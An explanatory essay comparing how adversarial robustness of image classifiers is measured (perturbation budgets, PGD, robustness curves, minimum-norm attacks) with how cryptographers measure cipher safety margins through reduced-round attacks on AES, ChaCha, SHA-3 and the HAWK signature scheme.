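# Robustness beyond the nominal perturbation budget, compared with cryptographic safety margins

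## Perturbation budgets, rounds and the comparison between them

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, and researchers usually report a single figure, the percentage of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each image by up to a fixed amount, called the perturbation budget or epsilon (ε). Cryptographers have a similar task when they judge a cipher, but they also report a safety margin. They remove some of the cipher's repeated steps, attack what remains, and record how far the best attack falls short of the full design.

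### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and gives a score to each class on a fixed list. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset with ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries, measure 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the classifier receives each picture as a list of 3,072 numbers. Training adjusts the classifier's internal parameters, called weights, to lower the loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct class a low score.

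An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. Usually the attacker adds a small perturbation to an ordinary image, so that a person still sees a cat but the classifier labels it a dog. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network that recognised 99.2% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. A simple one-step attack reduced its accuracy to 6.4% by shifting each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The change is visible, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that people can often still read the digit under noise of that size.

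### What 8/255 means

Researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation with one of two norms. The L-infinity norm (L∞) is the largest change the perturbation makes to any single number in the image. The L2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and machine-learning code usually rescales this to the range from 0 to 1. An L∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker change the red, green and blue values of every pixel at once, each by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. For example, a red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128.

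An L2 budget works more like a purse that all the pixels share. With ε = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, the attacker may spend everything on one colour value and move it halfway across its range, or may spread the change evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture and move each of the 3,072 numbers by a little over two steps. Going the other way, a perturbation that moves every number by the full 8 steps has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times that budget. A bare epsilon thus means very little until its author states the norm and the pixel scale. (Mądry and colleagues write ε = 8 for what most later papers write as 8/255.)

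All the inputs within ε of an image form a ball around it, although under L∞ the ball is shaped like a cube. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust models, sets the L∞ budget at 8/255 and the L2 budget at 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and the L∞ budget at 4/255 for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. These values come from earlier papers, where they were chosen so that the true label should stay the same everywhere inside the ball. A model's nominal budget is the ε for which its designers claim robustness, which is usually also the ε they used in training.

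Researchers do not expect real attackers to confine themselves to such balls. Carlini and colleagues call the restriction highly limited, but defend it by arguing that a model that fails against these small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. A model that withstands the small changes may still fail against realistic ones.

### Threat models and white-box access

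The perturbation budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. An attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one, such as a detector classifying a malicious program as harmless. Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, since an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

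The usual assumption is that the attacker has white-box access, meaning the complete model, including its weights, and knowledge of how the defence works. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, sometimes with a limit on the number of queries. A defence that holds against every white-box attacker also holds against black-box ones, but not the other way round.

White-box testing comes from cryptography, where it is called Kerckhoffs' principle. The designer of a cipher keeps only the key secret, a string of bits that the user can change at will, and assumes that the enemy knows the algorithm. Most of the classifiers that researchers compare have no secret, but Carlini and colleagues allow one on similar terms. It must be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. Random numbers that the defence draws afresh for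 every input can meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector that it adds to every output cannot, because the attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the output that the model would otherwise have given.

### Robust accuracy as a worst case

Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation in the ball. It is a worst-case measure, and random sampling can easily miss the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker who searches for it may find it at once.

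Checking every permitted version of an image by brute force is infeasible. At 8/255, each colour value can take up to 17 settings (8 steps down, 8 up, or no change), so a single CIFAR-10 image has up to 17^3,072 permitted versions, roughly a 1 followed by 3,780 zeros. Cleverer exact methods exist, but they do not scale to large networks. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy over all permitted versions is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

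Evaluators therefore attack the model and count the images it still classifies correctly. Finding a perturbation that works proves that the model is not robust on that image, but failing to find one proves nothing, since a better search might have succeeded. The measured accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and further attacks can only lower it. In the leaderboard in Croce and colleagues' paper, the leading CIFAR-10 model classifies 92.23% of unaltered images correctly and 66.58% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its designers had also tried another attack of their own choice, which brought the best known figure down to 66.56%. That gap is tiny, but it can be very large for models evaluated with unsuitable attacks or badly chosen settings, such as too few steps.

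A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation in the ball changes the model's answer on a given image, so counting certified images gives a lower bound on robustness. This bound is often far below what attacks suggest, especially when the model was not trained for certification, and each proof does not extend to other images. RobustBench excludes certificates and reports only upper bounds.

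### Adversarial training

The most direct way to make a classifier robust is to train it on the inputs that an attacker would choose. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\ \right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss. The inner maximum represents an attacker looking for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum represents a trainer choosing weights to keep that loss low on average. In practice the trainer repeats a short loop.

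1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point inside its ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, that is, for every colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Shift every colour value by a small fixed step in the harmful direction, and pull back any value that has left the ball.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
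5. Update the weights by ordinary gradient descent, using the altered images with their original labels.

Steps 1 to 4 make up an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which evaluators also use to test finished models. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, both on the 0-to-255 scale. Without the pulling back, a colour value that moved the same way each time would change by 14, which exceeds the budget.

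Step 5 does not obviously solve the problem in the formula, because the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. For smooth functions, the gradient at the exact inner maximum does give the right direction for updating the weights, by Danskin's theorem. Neural networks are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on experiments, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

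The resulting CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at the training budget. With ordinary training, the same kind of network reached 95.2% on unaltered images, so training for robustness lowered that accuracy. Epsilon enters the formula only as the limit on δ, so training does not reward correct answers just outside the ball. A model trained at 8/255 may still behave well at 10/255.

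In the same paper, Mądry and colleagues draw an early comparison with cryptography. They conjecture that an attacker who relies on gradients will not do much better than PGD, and they compare limiting attackers to gradients with cryptographers' practice of considering only adversaries with a feasible (strictly, polynomial) amount of computing time. They limit the attacker's method rather than computing time because researchers do not yet understand how much computation many machine-learning problems require. This comparison concerns the attacker's means, but cryptographers also report how well a design has held up, in a way that depends on how they build ciphers.

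### Ciphers, keys and rounds

A block cipher uses a key to scramble data in blocks of fixed length. Under any one key, no two blocks encrypt to the same result, so anyone who holds the key can reverse the process. The most familiar block cipher is AES, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specified in *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001). NIST (2023) revised the document but made no technical change to the algorithm. AES works on blocks of 128 bits, arranged as a square of 16 bytes.

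AES repeats a short sequence of operations called a round. Each round replaces every byte in the square according to a fixed table, shifts the rows sideways by different amounts, mixes the bytes within each column, and combines the result with a round key, a block of bits that a separate routine derives from the main key. The last round skips the column mixing. A single round hides little, so the cipher's strength comes from repeating it. AES runs 10 rounds with a 128-bit key, 12 with a 192-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key.

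Brute force, which means trying every key, can in principle break any cipher. A 128-bit key takes up to 2^128 trials. Aumasson (2019), in *Too Much Crypto*, supposes an attacker who has about a million processors and needs to break only one of about a million keys. Each processor would still need about 2^88 trials, and 2^88 nanoseconds is roughly the age of the universe. Cryptographers count any method that needs fewer operations than brute force as an attack, even if nobody could ever run it.

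A cipher repeats the same round, so a cryptanalyst can make it easier to attack by running fewer rounds. In the published description of AES, this only requires changing the number at which the loop ends. Fewer rounds make the relation between input and output simpler and leave patterns that an attacker can exploit. An attack on such a shortened version is called a reduced-round attack. The safety margin is the number of rounds in the specification minus the largest number that can be broken by a known attack. AES-128 has ten rounds, and on Aumasson's account of the useful attacks, seven can be broken, which leaves a margin of three. He regards most reduced-round attacks as good news for the designers, since they show that capable people spent a long time on the cipher without breaking the full version.

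### The question the comparison raises

Reporting that a model keeps 66.58% accuracy at 8/255, like reporting that nobody has broken the full AES, describes the outcome only at the setting the designers set out to defend. Neither result shows how close attackers came. Attacks on reduced-round versions show this for a cipher, which raises the question of what would show it for a classifier.

One candidate for a counterpart to the cryptographic safety margin is to attack the same model beyond its nominal budget, at 10/255, 12/255, 16/255 and higher, and plot robust accuracy against epsilon as a robustness curve. The headroom is how far past the nominal budget the curve stays above a floor that the evaluator fixed in advance. Another candidate is an attack-strength sweep, which keeps epsilon fixed and gives the attacker more steps, restarts or queries. The analogy alone doesn't justify calling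 either one a safety margin, because a larger epsilon gives the attacker more freedom, whereas removing rounds weakens the target, and because the leaderboard model above already fails on a third of the test images within its budget.

An attack that exceeds the stated perturbation budget does not break the defence, just as an attack on seven rounds does not break ten-round AES. Carlini and colleagues make this a rule for anyone who attacks published work. If the designers claim robustness to perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 1.5, an attacker must stay within that limit to refute the claim. Adversarial examples with an L∞ norm below 0.1 might show that the system has little practical use, which Carlini and colleagues consider important, but the designers did not claim robustness to them.

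Croce and colleagues, repeating a criticism by Carlini, list excessively large perturbations among the faults of an earlier benchmark called DEEPSEC, along with tests under threat models other than the one used in training. Yet Carlini and colleagues also tell evaluators to plot accuracy against the budget until accuracy reaches zero. The two positions are compatible if evaluators distinguish testing a model's robustness claim from measuring its robustness beyond the claimed budget. If designers claim robustness at 8/255, an attack at 12/255 provides information about the model's extra robustness, but the claim itself must be judged by attacks at 8/255.

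## How cryptographers measure a cipher's safety margin

A cipher's safety margin is the number of rounds it specifies minus the number in the longest shortened version that has been broken. Cryptographers disagree about what counts as breaking a shortened cipher, because an attack can beat brute force in theory and still need more data than anyone could ever collect.

### The procedure

Cryptographers write the work an attack takes as a power of two and call the exponent the security level in bits, so losing one bit halves the attacker's work. They find a block cipher's margin in the following steps.

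1. State what the attacker may do. Most attacks on AES assume chosen plaintexts, which means that the attacker picks blocks of data, sees how the cipher encrypts them under one unknown key, and tries to work out the key.
2. Cut the cipher down to a small number of rounds.
3. Look for the best attack on the short version, and record its time (counted in encryptions), its data (counted in plaintext blocks) and its memory.
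4. Compare the attack with brute force.
5. Add a round and start again, until no known attack beats brute force. The margin is the number of rounds left over.

Different people publish attacks on a cipher over decades, so its measured margin depends on how hard they have tried to break it. A cipher that nobody had studied would have a perfect margin by this method, because none of its rounds would have been broken. Aumasson considers having no published attacks the worst outcome for a new design, and notes that too little analysis was one reason some candidates dropped out of past competitions.

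### AES-128 from five rounds to ten

The table below gives the complexity of attacks on AES-128 with different numbers of rounds. The 2026 entry comes from Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, and the figures for older attacks come from Aumasson.

| Rounds | Year | Time (encryptions) | Data (blocks) | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2018 | 2^21.5 | about 3 million | 46 mebibytes |
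| 6 | 2018 | 2^80 | 2^26 | 512 gibibytes |
| 7 | 2013 | 2^99 | 2^97 | 2^100 bytes |
| 7 | 2026 | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 | 2^105 | about 2^94 bytes |
| 10 (full) | 2011 | 2^126.18 | 2^88 | small |
| 10 (full), brute force | – | 2^128 | one or two | negligible |

The times in the table aren't directly comparable, because each attack trades time against data and memory differently. The 2018 attacks were designed to keep data and memory within practical limits, and on six rounds they are slower than an attack from 2000, which takes about 2^44 encryptions. Extended to seven rounds, the 2018 method needs only 2^30 plaintexts but 2^146.3 encryptions, which is slower than trying every 128-bit key. Seven-round AES-128 therefore counts as broken only if the attacker may collect about 2^97 chosen plaintexts.

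Memory causes a similar difficulty. The 2^100 bytes in the 2013 attack are about 270 million times the capacity of all the hard drives shipped in 2016. Published time estimates also tend to ignore how slowly a computer reads from random places in a large memory. Aumasson suggests comparing attacks that use the same amount of hardware. Someone who could build 2^99 units of memory could build processors instead, and 2^28 processors could search all 2^128 keys by brute force in the time one processor takes for 2^100 steps. An attack that needs 2^100 steps and 2^99 units of memory is therefore no better than brute force in practice, even though it takes far fewer steps.

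With these reservations, seven rounds of AES-128 count as broken, which gives the margin of three rounds. Nasr and Carlini also cite attacks on nine of the 12 rounds of AES-192 and ten of the 14 rounds of AES-256, which leave margins of three and four rounds.

### ChaCha and SHA-3

ChaCha is a stream cipher, which turns a key into a long sequence of random-looking bits and combines them with the message. It runs 20 rounds and protects many web connections. In January 2020, when Aumasson reviewed the attacks, the best one reached seven rounds, leaving a margin of 13. That attack took about 2^237.7 operations, against 2^256 for brute force, and used output from 2^96 separate runs of the cipher. Attacking five rounds took 2^16 operations, and attacking six took 2^116.

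SHA-3 is a family of hash functions, which reduce data of any length to a short digest. A hash function has no key to recover, so the margin depends on what the attacker wants. In a collision attack, the attacker looks for two inputs with the same digest. By January 2020, researchers had found collisions for five of SHA-3's 24 rounds, using graphics processors for between 40 hours and 20 days, which leaves a margin of 19 rounds. In a preimage attack, the attacker looks for an input that produces a given digest. These attacks reached only four rounds of the standard versions, which leaves a margin of 20.

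The count is very different for a distinguisher, which has the much weaker goal of showing that a function differs in some way from a random one. The designers of SHA-3 originally planned 18 rounds, but increased the number to 24 because other researchers found a distinguisher for all 18. Aumasson calls this kind of distinguisher the most contrived and meaningless type of attack ever.

### The 2026 attack on seven rounds

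Nasr and Carlini, of the AI company Anthropic, started from a version of the 2013 attack that uses 2^105 chosen plaintexts and 2^99 encryptions. They credit the new idea to a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, and say they mainly checked it.

Both attacks split the seven rounds into a four-round core, with one round before it and two after. Suppose 256 inputs to the core differ only in one byte, which takes each possible value once. The attacker records one byte of the output for each input, giving a list of 256 bytes. Four rounds of AES can produce only a small fraction of the 2^2048 conceivable lists, so the attacker prepares a table of the relevant ones in advance. The attacker then guesses some key bytes in the outer rounds, uses them to undo those rounds on real ciphertexts, and looks up the resulting list in the table. A match suggests that the guess was right.

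With 2^105 plaintexts, the attacker has about 2^72 pairs of messages to test. Nine key bytes matter for each pair. Constraints leave 2^16 combinations for eight of them, and the ninth can take any of 256 values, so the main loop runs 2^72 × 2^16 × 2^8 = 2^96 times. Each pass needs 1,280 table lookups. Nasr and Carlini follow the usual convention and count one encryption as 160 lookups, one for each of sixteen bytes in each of ten rounds. Each pass is therefore equivalent to eight encryptions, and the total is 2^99 encryptions.

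The new attack avoids guessing the ninth byte. The S-box, the step of AES that replaces each byte, takes the byte's inverse in a number system with 256 elements and then applies an affine map, which is a linear transformation followed by the addition of a constant. This structure lets the attacker transform the lists so that the real one and the one in the table differ only by the same multiplication and addition applied to every entry. Nasr and Carlini construct a fingerprint of the list, called a Möbius bridge, that stays the same under every such change. The attacker can compare fingerprints without knowing the ninth byte, so the loop runs 2^88 times.

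Computing the fingerprint in the obvious way takes about 2^19 operations per pass, which would cancel the gain. Precomputed tables reduce this to 1,690 lookups and the total work to 2^91.4 encryptions. Nasr and Carlini reuse work from one pass to the next and switch to a fingerprint that is faster to compute, which reduces the lookups to fewer than 400 per pass and the total work to 2^89.3 encryptions.

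The attack still needs 2^105 plaintexts. According to *An improved attack on 7-round AES*, an independent explanation of the result, moving that much data at a terabyte per second would take roughly 20 trillion years. Nasr and Carlini point out that the largest of the attack's time, data and memory requirements has not changed, so this version is no improvement by the common measure, which takes the maximum of the three. They also give a balanced version that lowers the maximum from 2^99 to 2^96.3, a factor of about 6.5.

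Nobody can run the complete attack, so they tested what they could:

- For one random key, they tried all 2^32 values of four of the outer key bytes, and only the correct guess matched the right table entry.
- They ran the whole attack on a miniature version of AES with a 24-bit key and recovered all eight keys they tried.
- On real AES-128 cut to seven rounds, they recovered 50 out of 50 keys with two shortcuts. They used the secret key to pick out the rare useful pair of messages, and they built the one table entry that should match instead of enumerating the full table.
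- They timed the main steps of the old and new attacks on the same machine and measured a speed-up of about 360 times, where counting lookups had predicted about 840. After they applied their other optimisations to the old attack as well, the measured advantage of the new one was about 115 times.

A machine-checked proof also bounds how often wrong lists can match by accident. It assumes that wrong guesses give random lists, and it covers only the full fingerprint. The attack stores a shortened fingerprint, for which the argument depends on the experiments.

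Outside readers mostly treat the AES result as a small step. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, calls it a modest constant-factor improvement and doubts whether the theoretical saving would hold in a real run. The gain in the timings is smaller but still well above a hundredfold, which partly resolves his doubt. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) argues that the fair figure is the 2.7-bit gain in the balanced version. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, describes Anthropic's findings as early but worth watching. Several researchers behind the earlier attacks commented on a draft, but the paper does not record what they concluded.

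This work left the safety margin of AES-128 at three rounds. A margin counted in rounds changes only when an attack reaches another round, so it does not reflect a large drop in the effort needed to attack the rounds already broken.

### How much margin is enough

In 2009 Schneier argued that AES had too small a safety margin. In a passage that Aumasson quotes, he wrote that "cryptography is all about safety margins" and proposed that anyone who can break n rounds of a cipher should design it with 2n or 3n. He suggested 16 rounds for AES-128, 20 for AES-192 and 28 for AES-256, and was open to more, so that nobody would have to keep revising the standard. Since seven rounds of AES-128 have been broken, it would have 14 to 21 rounds under his rule, instead of its actual ten.

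Aumasson argues for fewer rounds. The table compares the two proposals, with the number of broken rounds taken from the attacks above.

| Algorithm | Rounds now | Rounds broken | Margin now | Schneier's proposal | Aumasson's proposal | Margin under Aumasson's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| AES-192 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| AES-256 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 28 | 11 | 1 |
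| ChaCha | 20 | 7 | 13 | – | 8 | 1 |
| SHA-3 (collisions) | 24 | 5 | 19 | – | 10 | 5 |

His main evidence is that improvements to attacks have become smaller over time. Cryptanalysts reduced the work needed to break six rounds of AES from 2^72 in 1998 to 2^44 in 2000, but made much less progress on seven rounds in the following two decades. For seven rounds of AES-192, the work fell from 2^155 in 2000 to 2^146 in 2018, which is still far from practical. On seven rounds of ChaCha, eleven years of research using the same technique reduced the attack's complexity by about a dozen bits, from 248. He thinks that large improvements come from new kinds of attack, and that these have become unlikely for well-studied designs.

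He also objects to treating every attack as equally serious, and proposes four grades:

- Analysed: the attack exploits the cipher's structure but is no better than brute force in practice.
- Attacked: the attack needs fewer operations than brute force but remains impossible to carry out, for example 2^220 operations against a 256-bit cipher.
- Wounded: the cost is close enough to the practical range that further improvements could bring it there, for example 2^100.
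- Broken: someone could carry out the attack now or in the near future, for example at 2^80.

Only the last two grades require action, and Aumasson chose his round numbers so that the algorithms should never reach either. On his scale, six-round AES-128 is broken. Seven-round AES-128 is harder to grade. A time of 2^89.3 would put it between wounded and broken, but Aumasson gives an attack with time 2^100 and memory 2^80 as an example of what makes a cipher merely analysed, and the seven-round attacks need much more memory than that. If only broken versions counted, the margin of AES-128 would be four rounds.

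To show how impractical even 2^100 operations are, Aumasson imagines 10 billion processors that each test 10 billion keys a second. He concludes that they would need more than twelve thousand years to have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the key. His figures give about twelve thousand seconds, a little over three hours, and about 400 years for the complete search. Nobody has 10 billion such processors, so the attack remains out of reach, but the corrected figure shows why he was right to put 2^100 in the danger zone.

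Schneier accepts that an attack can succeed on paper without threatening a cipher in practice. When AES was chosen in 2000, he predicted that someone would find an academic attack on it within five years, but that nobody would ever find one that could read encrypted traffic. He and Aumasson disagree about what the spare rounds are for. Aumasson starts from known attacks and how fast they have improved, and considers the remaining risk far smaller than that of software bugs and stolen keys. Schneier wants protection against attacks that nobody has thought of, and past progress is a weak guide to those.

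The speed gained by cutting rounds also differs between algorithms. Dropping from ten rounds to nine would make AES-128 only about 1.1 times as fast, a small gain for losing a third of its margin. Eight rounds of ChaCha would run 2.5 times as fast as twenty, but one improved attack could then use up the whole margin. Designers who cut rounds have sometimes misjudged the margin. An early version of Kravatte, a relative of SHA-3, used only four or six rounds in each of its parts and aimed for 128-bit security. Cryptanalysts soon found attacks that needed less than 2^128 time, data and memory, though Aumasson doubts whether they amount to a real break.

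The 2026 attack on AES supports Aumasson in one respect, because a new idea and a lot of computing did not break even one more round. A preliminary result on LEA, a cipher for small devices, is less favorable to him. LEA has 24 rounds, and the best published attack on 13 of them needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 work. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an attack on the same 13 rounds that uses fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic had not yet published the details, but if the result holds, 13-round LEA is completely broken, where the best earlier attack was impractical. The full cipher would still have 11 more rounds, but those rounds would now separate it from a practical attack, so it would be much closer to being broken in practice than the same count suggested before.

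### Attacks that reach every round

AES-128 has no margin by the strict definition, because the 2011 biclique attack covers all ten rounds and needs 2^126.18 encryptions, about 3.5 times fewer than brute force. The attack saves work by reusing parts of the calculation from one key to the next. Aumasson argues that it would take more resources than brute force in practice once everything is included. Cryptographers leave it out when they say that seven rounds are broken, so the resulting margin of three rounds depends on a judgement about which attacks to ignore.

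The related-key attacks of 2009 work against all 14 rounds of AES-256. In a related-key attack, the attacker sees data encrypted under several keys that differ in ways the attacker has specified. With four such keys, the attack on AES-256 takes 2^99.5 time and data and 2^77 memory, far below the 2^256 time of brute force. The corresponding attack on AES-192 takes 2^176 time. These results don't threaten ordinary encryption, because a system that generates its keys independently and at random never gives an attacker such related keys to exploit. They do show that the safety margin depends on the threat model, since AES-256 has four spare rounds when the attacker sees data encrypted under a single key and none when the attacker can obtain data encrypted under related keys.

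### What one round is worth

The same margin can mean different things for different ciphers, because a round adds more security to some designs than to others. In their slides Keller, Bar-On and colleagues (2018), in *Make AES great again!*, recall a rule of thumb among cryptographers that the security level of a good block cipher should grow exponentially with the number of rounds. DES, the American standard from the 1970s that AES replaced, fails this test. Two general techniques, differential and linear cryptanalysis, follow patterns through the cipher round by round, and as a result its security level grows only linearly. Three spare rounds of DES would thus protect much less than three spare rounds of AES. (Whether a classifier's robustness changes with epsilon in any comparably regular way is a separate question.)

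For AES, Keller and colleagues list security levels of 10 bits at four rounds, 32 at five, 42 at six and 99 at seven, with no attack better than brute force at eight. The small step from 32 to 42 broke the pattern of levels roughly doubling with each round. Their new attack lowered the five-round figure to 22 bits, which restored the pattern, and they announced, with some irony, that AES was a good cipher again. The doubling still holds if the 2026 time of 2^89.3 replaces the 99, but the fact that a better attack made the design look better shows how much such a pattern depends on which attacks people have found.

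### HAWK and the loss of security through a single insight

HAWK is a proposed digital signature scheme whose security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Its secret key describes a hidden transformation between two lattices. The designers choose a dimension large enough to make the best known attack infeasible. HAWK has no rounds to remove, so any safety margin lies in the estimated amount of computation that attack needs. After withstanding two rounds of public review, HAWK became one of nine candidates to reach the third, as NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) reports.

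In 2025 van Gent and Pulles had already proved, in *HAWK*, that an attacker who knew a nontrivial automorphism of the lattice, a kind of symmetry, could recover the key, cutting HAWK's security bits by about half. Nobody knew how to find one for HAWK, and van Gent and Pulles stated that their result did not affect its security. In July 2026 Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, showed how to compute one from the public key, using a method that Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours of work.

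The slowest part of an attack on HAWK is a search for the shortest vectors in a lattice, and the number of operations it takes grows exponentially with the dimension. For HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, the designers calculated that an attacker would need to search in blocks of 452 dimensions. The symmetry reduces this to 257. By the specification's method of estimating attacks, Straznickas and Weis reduce the work of recovering a key from 2^150 to at most 2^108 operations for HAWK-512, and from 2^288 to at most 2^182 for HAWK-1024. Both attacks remain infeasible. The attack does recover the key for HAWK-256, a weakened version that the designers had published as a challenge, in a few hours on one server, so anyone can check that it works.

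The loss affected every version at once. Larger parameters would restore the security but sacrifice the small keys that made HAWK attractive. The HAWK team had known of the attack since June. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), they withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the public announcement.

This had not shown up in reduced versions. The symmetry had been in the design from the start, and the estimates for small and large parameters all relied on the assumption that attackers could not use it. On Cryptography Engineering, Green expects symmetric ciphers such as AES to be less exposed to such surprises, because their designers can make them as messy as they like, while public-key schemes need a neat mathematical structure to work. AES does have some neat structure in its S-box, which the 2026 attack exploited to save just under ten bits on seven rounds.

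## Drawing an accuracy-versus-epsilon curve and checking it

Cryptographers measure a cipher's margin by adding rounds until no attack works. To draw a classifier's robustness curve, an evaluator raises the perturbation budget, epsilon, until an attack works on every image. Rounds come in whole numbers but epsilon can take any value, so the evaluator also has to decide how closely to space the measurements.

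### From distances to a curve

Every image has a minimal adversarial distance, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify it:

$$d(x,y)=\min\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta)\neq y\}$$

Here f(x+δ) is the class the model predicts for the perturbed image, and every colour value must stay between 0 and 1. If the model misclassifies the unaltered image, the distance is zero.

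A model withstands every perturbation up to ε on an image exactly when the image's distance is greater than ε. For n test images with distances d₁ to dₙ, robust accuracy is therefore

$$R(\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{number of images with } d_i>\varepsilon}{n}$$

The curve starts at the clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on unaltered images. It can only fall or stay level as epsilon grows, because any perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 10/255.

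Suppose that ten images have L∞ distances of 0, 3, 5, 7, 8.5, 9, 10, 12, 15 and 21, in units of 1/255. Nine of them are above zero, so the curve starts at 90%. Six are above 8, which gives a robust accuracy of 60% at the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The curve falls to 30% at 10 and 10% at 16, and reaches zero at 21. (A distance of 8.5 is possible because attacks usually treat colour values as continuous. If the attacker has to save the result as an ordinary image file, only whole steps count, and that image's distance becomes at least 9.)

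### Area and slope

Draw each image as a horizontal bar with length dᵢ and thickness 1/n, and stack the bars with the longest at the bottom. The right-hand edge of the stack is the robustness curve, so the area under the curve is the mean distance:

$$\int_0^\infty R(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

The ten distances add up to 90.5, so the area is 9.05. Carlini and colleagues recommend the mean or median distance as the most useful single number when the attack has no budget limit. The mean depends heavily on a few very robust images. If the last distance were 42 instead of 21, the mean would rise from 9.05 to 11.15, even though accuracy at budgets of 8 and 10 would be the same. The median, which lies between 8.5 and 9, would not change.

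The slope shows where the distances are concentrated. With many images the staircase becomes nearly smooth, and its steepness at ε equals the density p of distances there:

$$-\frac{dR}{d\varepsilon}=p(\varepsilon)$$

In the example, accuracy falls by 30 points between 0 and 8, or just under 4 points per 1/255. It then falls by another 30 points between 8 and 10, or 15 points per 1/255. If the model was trained at 8/255, that drop is a cliff, and it means that many images have distances only slightly larger than the training budget. The mean would not show this, because ten images that all had a distance of 9.05 would give the same area, with an accuracy of 100% at 9 and zero at 9.05.

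### Three ways to measure it

Evaluators estimate the distances with attacks, in three ways that differ in how they use a given amount of computing. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that compares attacks, allows each attack 2,000 passes through the network per image. A typical attack step uses one forward pass to get the prediction and one backward pass to get the gradient, so 2,000 passes allow 1,000 steps.

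The simplest method is to run a fixed-budget attack such as PGD at several values of ε and count the surviving images each time. Ten values would leave 100 steps for each and give ten points on the curve, with no information about accuracy between them. If the example were measured only at 0, 8 and 16, the results would be 90%, 60% and 10%, which don't show that most of the last drop happens before 10. The separate runs can also be inconsistent, since a search at 10/255 may miss a perturbation that the search at 8/255 found. An evaluator can count each success at every larger budget too, but should look at the raw figures first, because such inconsistencies are a sign that the attack is weak.

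A binary search uses the same fixed-budget attack to estimate each image's own distance. Cinà and colleagues start at 1/255 for L∞ and double ε after each failure. Once the attack succeeds, the distance should lie between the last two values, so they keep halving that interval. They allow ten rounds in total. A perfect attack on the image at 8.5 would fail at 1, 2, 4 and 8, succeed at 16, 12, 10, 9 and 8.5, and fail at 8.25. If an imperfect attack fails at a budget where it could have succeeded, the search moves to larger budgets and overestimates the distance.

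Minimum-norm attacks search directly for the smallest successful perturbation. They use all their steps in one search per image. The evaluator then sorts the perturbation sizes and reads off the accuracy at any ε without running the attack again.

### A minimum-norm attack step by step

Finding the closest adversarial example is harder than finding any adversarial example inside a ball. An attack can keep a perturbation inside the ball by pulling it back whenever it leaves, but there is no equally simple way to pull an image back into the region where the model errs. The Carlini–Wagner attack, for a long time the standard choice for L2, handles this by minimising the perturbation's size plus a penalty for images that the model still classifies correctly. The best weight for this penalty differs from image to image. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial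 Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports best values between 2⁻¹¹ and 2⁵ on MNIST, so the attack has to run repeatedly with different weights.

Their own attack, DDN, has no penalty. It shrinks the ball slightly whenever the current image fools the model and enlarges it slightly otherwise. On 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN took less than ten minutes, while the Carlini–Wagner attack took over 35 hours. DDN also gave better results in the untargeted case, where any wrong answer counts.

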